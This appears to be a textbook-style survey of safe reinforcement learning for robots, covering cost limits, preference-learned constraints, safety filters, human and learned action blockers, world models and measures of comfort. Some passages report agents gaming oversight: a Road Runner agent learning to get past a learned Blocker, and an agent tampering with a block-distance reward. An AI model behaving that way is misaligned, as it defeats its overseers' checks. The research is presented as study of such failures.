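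A limit on average cost can still allow reckless trips. In the same example, a robot that follows the reckless policy A on one trip in five and B on the others has an average cost of 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10, exactly the limit. It earns 8.4 points a trip, which is more than B alone and the most that any mixture of the two policies can earn within the limit.

A limit on average cost doesn't cap the harm in a single run. Ninety-nine harmless runs and one with a cost of 10 average out to 0.10. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 200 counts only 13 per cent as much as one at the start. The limit doesn't protect anyone during training, because the penalty weight λ rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit.

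### Learning the limit from comparisons

Engineers can write a cost function for collisions more easily than for driving that is uncomfortable or too close to other cars. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, therefore learn the cost and the limit from labels. A rater says which of two runs was safer and whether each was safe enough. The model adds up a learned cost C for each run, with the limit set at 0:

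P(run 1 is safer than run 2) = σ(C₂ − C₁)

P(a run is safe) = σ(−C)

The second formula treats the yes-or-no label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit.

A model like this can correctly classify every run as safe or unsafe and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose the limit is 20. Nine runs each have a true cost of 10, and a tenth, in which the robot hits one obstacle and stumbles into others, has a cost of 200. The average is 29, so the policy is unsafe. The model might score each safe run at −1 and the unsafe one at 3. These scores fit every safety label, but their average is −0.6, so the policy counts as safe during training. Li and colleagues argue that real safety costs are often lopsided in this way because one collision tends to lead to more.

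They correct for this with a margin δ, which they call a dead zone. For unsafe runs, the model uses σ(C − δ) instead of σ(C) as the probability that the run is unsafe, which raises the cost of those runs further. If the unsafe run's score rises from 3 to 10, the average becomes 0.1 and training rejects the policy. While the policy is learning, the program adjusts δ so that the number of runs the model classifies as unsafe roughly matches the number labeled unsafe.

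The table shows the true cost of the trained policies in three simulated navigation tasks.

| Task | Limit | Trained on the real cost | Learned cost, no dead zone | Learned cost with dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push a box | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Press the right button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

With the dead zone, the robot earned almost as much reward in the goal and button tasks as one trained on the real cost, but a third less in the box task. In the button task, the model without a dead zone was slightly more accurate (82 per cent against 80), but its policy exceeded the limit by 27 per cent. A learned limit therefore needs testing on the behaviour it produces as well as on the labels.

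A program, not a person, judged these runs, answering up to 20,000 queries per task using the true cost. The method assumes that labels contain no mistakes, but a human rater would have to decide whether a run of 1,000 steps with about 20 collisions fell just inside or just outside the limit. The proof shows that the dead zone raises the scores of unsafe runs, but not that it raises them by the right amount. In tests, a margin of 1 worked well and a margin of 2 made the robot overcautious.

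### When raters share a limit but not a goal

Li's method needs labels that are only about safety. In ordinary comparisons, safety is mixed with everything else the rater wants. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to recover a safety limit from such labels when the raters have different goals. One person may want her drink quickly and another may want the robot to stay quiet, but neither wants it to scald her. Lin and Brown write each rater's reward as

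r(s, a, z) = r_user(s, a, z) + r_share(s, a)

where z stands for her goal, which the program can't observe. The shared part is −K for an unsafe action and 0 for any other. The aim is to carry the shared part over to a new task whose own reward ignores safety.

If the safety penalty K is large enough, every rater provably prefers every safe run to every unsafe one, and a reward model fitted to unlimited labels ranks them the same way. K must be more than twice the number of steps times the largest reward, in absolute value, that a rater's own goal gives to a step. For 50-step runs with user rewards between −1 and 1 per step, a safe run could be worth as little as −50 to a rater and an unsafe run as much as +50 before the penalty, so K must exceed 100.

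They also prove that once a large enough majority of the labels comes from one group, the learned reward ranks all runs exactly as that group does. The threshold depends on how far apart the group ranks the runs that raters disagree about. With 100 possible runs, and at least 24 others ranked between the two runs in every disputed pair, the threshold is 99/124, or about 80 per cent.

The majority's control over the learned reward doesn't weaken the safety limit, because the majority shares that limit. But adding the learned reward to a new task's reward also brings in the majority's goal. Lin and Brown tested this with one group supplying ten times as many labels as each of the others. The robots were unsafe in many tasks when the learned reward had a low weight. A high weight made them safe, but they did well only in tasks that matched the majority's goal.

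Lin and Brown therefore combine skills instead of rewards:

1. A network reads 16 comparisons from one rater and summarises her goal in four numbers.
2. A skill policy takes these numbers as an input and learns the behaviour that such a rater would prefer.
3. The program freezes the skill policy and trains a second policy to choose the four numbers at each step, using only the new task's reward.

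In one test, the raters wanted a ball to reach one of four corners while avoiding hazards, and in the new tasks it had to reach other places on the map. If every skill avoids what all the raters want to avoid, a combination of skills should avoid it too. The proof assumes that the skills are learned perfectly, and more violations are possible when they are learned less well.

The table gives averages over six simulated tasks. Reward is relative to an agent that knew the real safety cost, and cost is relative to an agent that ignored safety.

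| Training | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real safety cost | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus a reward learned from mixed labels, weighted equally | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Task reward plus a reward learned from safety-only labels | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Skills trained through a learned reward | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills trained directly from labels | 0.92 | 0.02 |

When one group supplied most of the labels, the averages for the skill methods changed by less than 0.02, while those for the combined reward got worse by at least 0.1. Safety-only labels gave the best results. Lin and Brown took this approach from Safe RLHF, a method for language models. It is therefore better to ask about safety separately, or have raters attach a safety reason to each label, when designers can. The skill method is useful when only mixed labels exist.

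These labels were synthetic too, and the raters agreed perfectly about what was unsafe. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, task performance hardly changed but safety got worse. The experiments used a penalty of only 10, because a larger one made it hard for agents to explore. In the task of moving at a set speed between two walls, the theorem would require a penalty above 128 for the 64-step clips that the program compared, so it doesn't guarantee the good results there.

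### Limits for vision-language-action models

SafeVLA, a 2025 method, applies the Lagrange multiplier to vision-language-action models (VLAs). It fine-tunes a robot policy in simulated homes, where engineers have coded safety costs for hazards such as fragile objects, dangerous equipment and blind spots. In Tayal and Nambi's tests, the average safety cost of a navigation run was 13.2 after fine-tuning for the task alone and 1.8 with SafeVLA. When the robot also had to fetch an object, SafeVLA reduced the cost less, from 14.1 to 9.0.

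Tayal and Nambi object that SafeVLA limits only the average cost and applies its penalty everywhere, even where the robot is in no danger. Their own method, ShieldVLA, estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from where it is:

V(s) = max over policies of [min over t of γᵗ ℓ(sₜ)]

Here ℓ is the safety margin at each moment, positive when the robot is safe and negative during a violation. V is the worst margin, discounted over time, that the robot will reach even if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose the robot with the hot drink is half a metre from the chair and moving too fast to stop. ℓ is still positive because the robot hasn't hit anything, but V is negative because a collision is unavoidable.

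A network learns a version of V that also depends on the next action. When this estimate is above a small threshold, the policy learns only from the task reward, and when it is below, the policy learns only to raise the estimate.

The margins come from a vision-language model that scores each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. Engineers chose the questions and their weights. Each run gets a single yes-or-no label for whether anything unsafe happened, and these labels calibrate the scores.

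| Simulated task | SafeVLA: safe success | SafeVLA: cost | ShieldVLA: safe success | ShieldVLA: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a simple car past obstacles | 22% | 2.66 | 32% | 1.30 |
| Drive a small robot through a cluttered room | 34% | 14.6 | 54% | 6.90 |
| Navigate a home | 59% | 1.82 | 68% | 1.44 |
| Fetch an object in a home | 34% | 8.98 | 49% | 5.50 |
| Reach past an obstacle with an arm | 34% | 13.4 | 45% | 3.50 |

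Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA's safety cost is on average 57 per cent lower than SafeVLA's, although the five reductions in their table average about 47 per cent and range from 21 to 74. The rate of safe success, which means reaching the goal without a single violation, rose by 13 percentage points on average. In three of the five tasks, however, the robot still failed or broke a safety rule in more than half of its runs.

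Much of the improvement comes from the gate itself. When the researchers used the same safety estimate as an ordinary penalty with a multiplier instead of a gate, safe success in the cluttered room fell from 54 to 33 per cent and the cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8. Replacing the detailed image scores with a simple collision signal cut the cost to 2.8 but also reduced safe success to 31 per cent, because the gate closed too early and kept the robot from doing its task.

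Most VLAs have no such safety training, and the usual tests record only whether they finish the task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore added safety checks to two existing simulated benchmarks and tested 24 policies. A run counts as unsafe if, for example, the robot presses on furniture with more than 200 newtons, pushes a nearby object more than 5 millimetres, or tilts what it is carrying by more than 15 degrees. The checks depend on the task, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

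Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90 per cent of tabletop tasks, yet 18 to 28 per cent of their runs were unsafe. In the kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 per cent of each policy's successful runs broke at least one safety rule. More successful policies aren't always safer. GR00T-N1.7 completed 25 percentage points more tabletop tasks than the older OpenVLA-7B, but only 72 per cent of its runs were safe, compared with 77 per cent of OpenVLA-7B's.

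No people appear in the simulated scenes, so these figures don't measure danger to people. Fan and colleagues took the 200-newton limit from ISO/TS 15066, which concerns contact with the human body, and applied it to furniture. Nudging a salt shaker by 5 millimetres also counts as a violation. The researchers therefore report severity separately, and a force of 201 newtons counts for much less than one of 500. The checks can also supply training labels. When the group used these labels to fine-tune one policy with direct preference optimisation, the policy's share of safe runs on one set of tasks rose from 85 to 91 per cent.

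### Filters that override actions

A filter checks each action just before the robot carries it out. In a control barrier filter, engineers write a function h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. A common rule limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

For a robot that must stay at least half a metre from a person, h can be the distance between them minus 0.5 metres. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second when h is 1 metre, at up to 0.3 metres per second when h is 0.3 metres, and not at all when h is 0.

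As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the filter replaces the policy's action with the closest one that obeys the rule:

u* = the u that minimises ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to the rule on h

If the policy sends the robot towards a seated person at 0.8 metres per second when h is 0.3, the filter reduces that speed to 0.3 metres per second and does not change any sideways movement.

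Unlike an average limit, this rule applies at every step. The robot never crosses the boundary if h describes the danger correctly, the sensors are accurate and the robot can always carry out the corrected action. Those conditions are hard to meet outside a laboratory. *SafeDojo* notes that barrier filters need precise geometry and camera calibration, which are impractical for robots in unfamiliar places.

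Mulkana's group added a filter to their trained arm before the arm touched anyone. The filter caps the kinetic energy of the moving gripper at 0.30 joules, which limits a mass of 0.93 kilograms to about 0.8 metres per second. In 360 handovers with 12 people, the force stayed below 10 newtons. The filter guarantees the speed limit but not the force limit, because the same energy produces more force against a stiff surface than a soft one. The researchers chose the energy cap by experiment, so the evidence for the force limit comes from the handovers.

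A filter can also make the task harder. Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with a barrier method that works from camera images. In home navigation, the barrier method had the lowest safety-violation score, 1.22, but only 24 per cent of its runs were safe successes, against ShieldVLA's 68. Yang, Werner, de Sa and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, suggest that filtered robots become too cautious because the policy has never learned about the filter. They apply the filter during training and add a matching term to the reward. A humanoid robot trained this way worked safely without the filter, but safety then depends on how well the network has learned the limit.

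Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues instead for safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as protected zones around people. Hamed Hassani, an engineer quoted in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, warns that safety "can't rest on a single guardrail at the end". The two positions are compatible, because an independent filter can keep an arm away from a face but can't recognise that the cup in the robot's hand contains bleach.

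### Written rules

Models trained on language can apply rules that no one knows how to write as an equation. Slashdot's *Google's DeepMind Unveils Safer Robot Advances With 'Robot Constitution'* describes an early example of this approach from January 2024. AutoRT, a system for gathering robot training data, used a language model to choose tasks for robots and instructed it to avoid tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. Such broad rules are easy to check, but they would make it hard for a home robot to do ordinary tasks such as serving someone a drink.

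Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models judge robot behaviour as people do. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet and colleagues (2025) also generated sets of rules, or constitutions, from data. With the best of these, a model's answers matched the benchmark's 84.3 per cent of the time, more often than with rules written by people or with no rules. People can read and edit the generated rules, which they can't do with the weights of a reward model.

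Even so, about one answer in six was wrong, and a correct answer doesn't ensure a safe movement. A model may correctly answer that hot drinks should be kept away from children and still miscalculate the distance to a child's hand. Written rules can cover hazards that filters miss, but they need a separate mechanism to enforce them.

### Who decides what is unsafe?

Human judgement played a smaller part in these systems than the names of some methods suggest.

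| System | How it applies the limit | Source of the safety signal in the robot tests |
|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | Penalty in the reward, then a filter | Measured force and a threshold set by engineers |
| SafeVLA | Limit on average cost | Hazards coded by engineers |
| Cost model with a dead zone | Limit on average learned cost | Labels computed from a coded cost |
| Skills from crowd preferences | Choice among learned skills | Labels computed from a coded penalty |
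| ShieldVLA | Gate between task and safety training | A vision-language model's scores, with one safety label per run |
| SafeVLA-Bench | Checks after the run | Thresholds set by engineers |
| ASIMOV constitutions | Written instructions | People's judgements of what a robot should do |

Both methods for learning limits from preferences therefore recovered a limit that engineers had already coded. Real raters may disagree about where the limit lies. Someone who uses a walking frame may consider a robot passing at arm's length dangerous, while her grandson doesn't notice it. Lin and Brown's theorem on shared safety doesn't cover such disagreement, because it requires everyone to mark the same actions as unsafe. Coded costs, meanwhile, leave out whether the person felt safe.

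## How can an agent learn what is dangerous without doing it?

Safe exploration is the problem of learning a task without making dangerous mistakes along the way. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a self-driving car that learns to avoid posts only by hitting one. A limit on average cost does not protect anyone while the agent is still learning. Comparing clips of real behaviour doesn't either, because a person can mark a collision as bad only after it has happened.

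A person can stop the agent's car just before it hits a post, or the car can hit the post in a simulator. Many tasks have no good simulator, so some researchers train a neural network to act as one.

### Blocking dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues have a person check each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. If an action would cause a catastrophe, she replaces it with a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. Meanwhile, a classifier called the Blocker learns from her decisions which actions to stop. Once it performs well on decisions it wasn't trained on, it replaces her permanently. The researchers set it to block an action even when a catastrophe seems unlikely, because allowing a catastrophe is worse than blocking a harmless action.

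The researchers tested the method on three Atari games and defined a catastrophe for each. Two of them did the blocking for about 4.5 hours per game, and the Blocker then supervised the agent for 12 to 24 hours. Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in every game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
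| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

A last-moment change of action could prevent all of these catastrophes, so the person needed no skill at the game. Blocking an action can't prevent a disaster that is unavoidable by the time anyone can see it coming. In Pong, for example, the mistake that loses a point often comes hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

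For comparison, the researchers gave other agents a large penalty for each catastrophe but stopped blocking them after the human phase. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot how bad the mistake was and had to repeat it from time to time to relearn. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

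An agent that gains from a catastrophe will tend to find whatever gaps the Blocker has. In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote, and dying at the right moment sends the player back through part of level 1. The agent earned more points there than on level 2, so it gained by dying. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker didn't recognise the danger, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

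Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed as

time = seconds per decision × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, a person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, and the agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took about 4.4 hours. The total was this low because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, it attempted one in about 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days, so training a Blocker takes more human time when the agent is safer. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and watching them all would take a person at least a year.

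Fatigue, delays and cost also limit how long a person can supervise a robot's training, as Liu et al. (2026) point out in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an agent that learns when to interrupt a robot, what to do instead and when to hand back control. A person can still take over if this agent fails.

### Judging imagined behaviour

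People can also judge dangerous behaviour that never took place. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called ReQueST, which trains a network on recordings of an environment to predict what each action will lead to. This learned simulator, often called a world model, generates clips of hypothetical behaviour. A person labels each moment of a clip as good, neutral or unsafe, a reward model learns from the labels, and the program generates new clips. The agent starts acting in the real environment only when the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.

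The program looks for four kinds of clip:

- clips on which several copies of the reward model disagree
- clips with the highest predicted reward, which can reveal reward hacking
- clips with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of danger
- clips unlike any the person has labelled

For the robot with the hot drink, the clip with the highest predicted reward might show it sliding the cup quickly across the table. The person could mark this as unsafe before the robot tried it.

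In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map while avoiding a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in testing. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents whose labels came from real runs had learned nothing about the trap and failed 75 per cent of the time.

The test favoured ReQueST because the researchers put the trap where real training runs would rarely reach it. When the final test began from the same place as training, labels from real runs worked as well as ReQueST or better. The result shows that imagined clips can reveal dangers an agent hasn't met. But the researchers wrote the simulator by hand and used a program to supply the labels, so the result doesn't show that a learned simulator is accurate enough or that people can judge its clips.

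Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested both of these points in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent saw a 3D arena through a first-person camera and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors explored the arena for 160 hours in total while trying not to fall, and a network learned to simulate the arena from their recordings. Contractors then spent 10 hours watching simulated clips and drawing a curve for each to rate every moment. The agent simulated 128 sequences of actions, carried out the first half of the one with the highest predicted reward, and then planned again.

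This agent collected two apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement learner collected all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them by contractors while exploring. The researchers then removed every recording that contained a fall, trained a new simulator and collected new curves. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, so it could learn to avoid the edge from the contractors' curves for clips that only came close to a fall.

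This works only if danger is visible as it approaches. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the robot lets go. They suggest recording drops with plastic cups, in the hope that the simulator will generalise to porcelain.

In another version of the arena, the distance between two blocks set the agent's reward. The ordinary learner pushed the blocks apart to get a high reward and barely did the task. ReQueST's agent learned to collect apples, because the contractors had drawn low values for moments when the agent was near the blocks. This protection depends on people recognising the tampering, and the researchers warn that future systems may tamper in ways people can't recognise.

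Planning was also slow. An episode that lasts about 15 seconds at normal speed took about 15 minutes, even with 50 machines running the simulations. The learned simulator wasn't accurate enough over a whole episode for the researchers to confirm that the agent was safe before letting it act.

### Giving the reason for a choice

Kazantzidis and colleagues wanted to spare the person the wait while a program searches for useful clips, and to give safety more weight in the reward. Their method, DROPJ ("Dream-World Reward Learning from One-Shot Human Preferences and Justifications"), has four steps:

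1. A network learns a simulator from recordings, which should include some unsafe behaviour.
2. A user drives in the simulator for a few minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose.
3. The program shows her pairs of short clips from these drives and asks whether each clip is safe. If only one is safe, it wins automatically. If neither is, the pair counts as a tie. If both are, she chooses the one she prefers.
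4. The agent uses the simulator and the learned reward to plan its actions in the real environment.

The reason for each choice changes its label. When one clip wins because the other is unsafe, it gets a label of 1. When it wins for any other reason, such as covering more ground, it gets 0.75. The reward model learns from these labels with the same cross-entropy loss as in Christiano's method, where the predicted probability P depends on the gap between the two clips' total rewards. The loss is lowest when P equals the label, which happens at

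gap = ln(label / (1 − label))

For a label of 0.75, this is ln 3, or about 1.1. For a label of 1, no finite gap is large enough. The force with which a label widens the gap is the label minus P:

| Current gap | P | Force from a label of 0.75 | Force from a label of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.20 | 0.05 |

Suppose the home robot's user prefers a clip of a quick delivery to a clip of a slow one. Training moves the gap between the two clips' scores towards 1.1 and narrows it if it grows larger. If she rejects a clip because the robot scalds someone, training keeps widening the gap between that clip and the one she preferred. Once that gap reaches 3, avoiding the scald outweighs two ordinary advantages of 1.1 each.

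Ordinary preference learning gives every clear choice a label of 1. DROPJ keeps that label for choices based on safety and gives the others weaker labels, so that safety comes first. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a proof that the resulting reward model prioritises safety, but the proof only compares how strongly each label affects training. It sets no upper limit on how often the agent will do something unsafe.

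The group tested DROPJ in a racing game that stood in for the real world, and counted driving on the grass or kerb as unsafe. An ordinary reinforcement learner spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training. DROPJ's agent spent none, because it trained entirely in the learned simulator. However, the 600 recorded drives included some deliberate mistakes.

The user drove in the simulator for five minutes, then answered 500 questions with reasons in about 66 minutes, only about four minutes longer than without them. ReQueST took more than three minutes to generate each clip, so training its best agent involved about four hours of waiting.

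In ten test drives, the agent trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than the two agents trained on preferences alone. It slowed down for bends and scored significantly lower than the better of those two. One person had supplied the main set of labels. An agent trained on a second person's answers to the same questions never touched the grass and scored about the same. Excluding questions that either person skipped, the two people disagreed on about 2 per cent of the answers that involved danger and 23 per cent of the rest.

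DROPJ still worked well when the researchers made 60 per cent of the answers about pairs of safe clips wrong, but the agent's performance collapsed once more than 15 per cent of the answers about danger were wrong.

A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars. The user named the most serious hazard in each pair, and each hazard had its own label. When the game had potholes but no other cars, lowering the pothole label from 1 to 0.95 produced an agent that almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Lowering the grass label instead had the opposite effect.

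With other cars on the road, the label of 0.75 for ordinary choices no longer gave a clear benefit, because it led to fewer collisions with cars but more driving on grass and into potholes. The researchers noticed that the user had rejected clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle but hadn't yet hit it. DROPJ treated these rejections as ordinary choices, so weakening them also discarded information about safety. The hazards also affected one another. When the researchers lowered the label for hitting cars, the agent hit more potholes because collisions pushed it into them.

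### An accurate simulator or an attentive person

DROPJ's simulator didn't have to be perfect. With 25 recorded drives instead of 600, the simulator could barely reproduce bends, yet the agent still drove fairly well and mostly stayed on the road. With 10, the agent could hardly drive. The agent also coped when the researchers changed the colour of either the grass or the road, but did much worse when they changed both.

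*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes how a learned simulator can produce convincing images that don't match reality, and how an early error grows in later predictions. Both of DROPJ's labellers skipped 172 of 600 questions, some because of visible glitches and others because the clips were ambiguous. A visible glitch wastes a question, but a believable clip in which a dangerous action turns out well could teach the agent that the action is safe.

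*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows how such an error can cause a crash. It tests safety filters that use a learned simulator to decide when to override an agent. A simulated car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training, and the existing filters reacted too late to prevent a collision. One of these filters becomes cautious when several predictions disagree, but here the predictions agreed and were wrong. Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with what the camera shows next and becomes more cautious as the error grows, which let it steer the car away in time. Because it must observe an error first, it would help less with a porcelain cup that slips without warning.

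Human supervisors make mistakes too. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot. All had experience of controlling robots remotely, and they tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled. Depending on the person and task, their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. The researchers had asked them to watch for failure and slow progress, so the study doesn't measure how well people notice danger. A Blocker trained on a supervisor's decisions can also learn her mistakes. In Road Runner, correcting the labels was enough to prevent most of the remaining deaths.

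## How are comfort, courtesy and satisfaction measured and fed back?

The supervisors in those studies watched for crashes, falls and stalled progress. A robot can avoid all three and still frighten or annoy the people around it. Suppose the robot with the hot drink passes the chair briskly at half a metre, with brakes that always stop it in time. The person in the chair may feel unsafe even though she is in no danger. If the robot creeps round her in a wide arc, she feels safe but is unhappy that her drink is lukewarm. She may also feel perfectly safe near a slow, quiet robot that could hit her because its sensor is faulty.

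Researchers use different measures for each of these, and often for the effort of working with the robot as well.

| Question | Usual measure | When researchers get it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the person safe? | Contact force, distance, time to collision | Continuously, from sensors |
| Did she feel safe? | A questionnaire on perceived safety | Once, after the session |
| Was she pleased? | The System Usability Scale, or her choice between two behaviours | After the session, or after each pair |
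| How much effort did it take? | The NASA Task Load Index | Once, after the session |

On the System Usability Scale, people rate how far they agree with ten statements about a system, such as that it is easy to use. The NASA Task Load Index covers mental and physical demands, time pressure and frustration. A questionnaire gives one result for a whole session, so a learning algorithm can't use it to identify when the robot frightened the person. Training needs judgements of particular stretches of behaviour, and those may not match what the same person later reports in a questionnaire.

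In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) reviewed what researchers have measured so far. They searched one database for work published from 2020 to 2025 and kept 20 of 199 records. All 20 studies trained a robot on feedback from real people and measured effects on both the robot and the people. The review names satisfaction as the most frequently measured human factor, but it cites five studies each for satisfaction and mental workload. Only one study measured trust, and only one measured perceived safety. Half of the 20 were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. Because the review excluded studies that didn't measure effects on people, perceived safety is probably measured even less often in the field as a whole.

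### Distances that people keep

Proxemics is the study of how much space people keep between themselves and others. The anthropologist Edward Hall, who introduced the term in the 1960s, described an intimate zone within about half a metre of the body, a personal zone out to about 1.2 metres, and wider zones for acquaintances and strangers. His figures came from middle-class Americans, and he stressed that people in other cultures keep different distances. Coroiu's group notes that the zones around a person change with a robot's speed and the situation. A fixed radius may therefore be too large for a narrow corridor and too small for a fast robot in an open room.

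Many robots have nevertheless learned to move through crowds with a fixed radius in their reward. Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, give a typical example:

- 1 point for reaching the goal
- −0.25 for a collision
- −0.1 + d/2 when the distance d to a person is less than 0.2 metres
- 0 otherwise

A robot loses 0.05 points per step for passing someone at 10 centimetres and none for passing at 25 centimetres, whatever its speed or direction. It can also score well on such a reward in ways people find unpleasant, such as repeatedly turning all the way round to avoid them.

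Wang and colleagues' method, FAPL, replaces the formula with a reward model trained on comparisons. The researchers first steered the robot through 500 simulated trips to give raters examples of good driving and then let it explore by itself, as PEBBLE does. Ten students and professionals in robotics then made 1,500 comparisons of clips about 15 seconds long. The table shows results with ten simulated pedestrians, who did not react to the robot.

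| Method | Reward | Share of time too close to someone | Seconds to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGL | Formula | 35.4% | 27.4 |
| CADRL | Formula | 25.8% | 34.7 |
| SARL | Formula | 17.2% | 32.5 |
| FAPL without the trips and exploration | Comparisons | 4.3% | 28.7 |
| FAPL | Comparisons | 2.5% | 30.1 |

The robots trained on comparisons kept their distance far better and were not much slower than the fastest of the other robots. However, the test favoured them, because it counted anything under 0.3 metres as too close, while the formula penalised only distances under 0.2 metres. The other robots were therefore not penalised for entering the outer 10 centimetres. The methods also used different learning algorithms. Since 0.3 metres is well inside Hall's intimate zone, a robot could score perfectly on this measure and still come closer than many people would like.

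Wang and colleagues also asked ten people, averaging about 22 years old, to walk around a large open space with a real robot. The participants didn't know which policy was controlling it, and afterwards rated its comfort and naturalness from 1 to 5. Those who had spent more than two seconds within 0.6 metres of the robot found FAPL the most comfortable. One participant liked that it turned aside early to make room, and another liked that it went round the crowd from the start. Both comments concern when the robot changed course, which a penalty on distance doesn't capture. Another participant disliked how often the robot stopped suddenly under the other two policies. Some of those stops may have come from a hardware protection rule that halted the robot whenever a policy called for a turn of more than 90 degrees.

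Some newer work removes people from the labelling. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, argue that people struggle to give enough accurate feedback about crowds, so a program labels each pair of clips by a written rule:

1. If only one clip contains a collision, the other wins with a label of 0.9.
2. Otherwise, the clip that makes more progress towards the goal wins with a label of about 0.7.
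3. The program moves that label up or down by less than 0.1, depending on how often the robot entered a pedestrian's danger zone in each clip.

Under this rule, a clip in which the robot gains one extra centimetre by cutting through people's danger zones is still preferred, with a label above 0.6. Keeping clear of people decides the preference only when both clips make exactly the same progress. The researchers report that robots trained this way beat earlier methods on standard navigation measures. But the engineers ranked speed above courtesy in the labels without input from pedestrians.

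### Comfort as the objective

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that moves or supports the wearer's body. Other people can't easily judge how it feels, so researchers ask the wearer. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) tuned an exoskeleton for comfort. They looked for the step length that each wearer liked best in Atalante, which walks for people who can't move their legs.

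Their algorithm, CoSpar, keeps a range of plausible curves for how much the wearer likes each step length. It picks one curve at random and tries the step length at its peak. The wearer says whether this felt better or worse than the previous gait, because people found it hard to remember more than two. She can also ask for longer or shorter steps, which counts as preferring the gait she asks for. The algorithm then updates the curves, assuming that

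P(1 ≻ 2) = Φ((f₁ − f₂) / (√2 σ))

where f is how much she likes a gait, σ is the noise in her judgement, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which here does the job of the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula. Each f describes a whole gait, so the algorithm doesn't have to divide the credit among moments.

Three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits, chosen from 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. They then walked with the gaits that the algorithm rated best, average and worst, in random order and without being told which was which. All three ranked them as the algorithm did. Random rankings would all match only once in 216 times, so the algorithm had learned something about each wearer, though gaits this far apart are a fairly easy test. The researchers also measured the wearers' energy use, but it did not reflect their preferences, since the exoskeleton did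 the walking.

A later version can tune many settings by searching along one line through the space of possible settings at a time. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues used it in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) and found that wearers' preferences were related to objective measures of how dynamic a gait was. Wearers also differed in what they valued, so using one comfortable gait for everyone would suit some of them badly.

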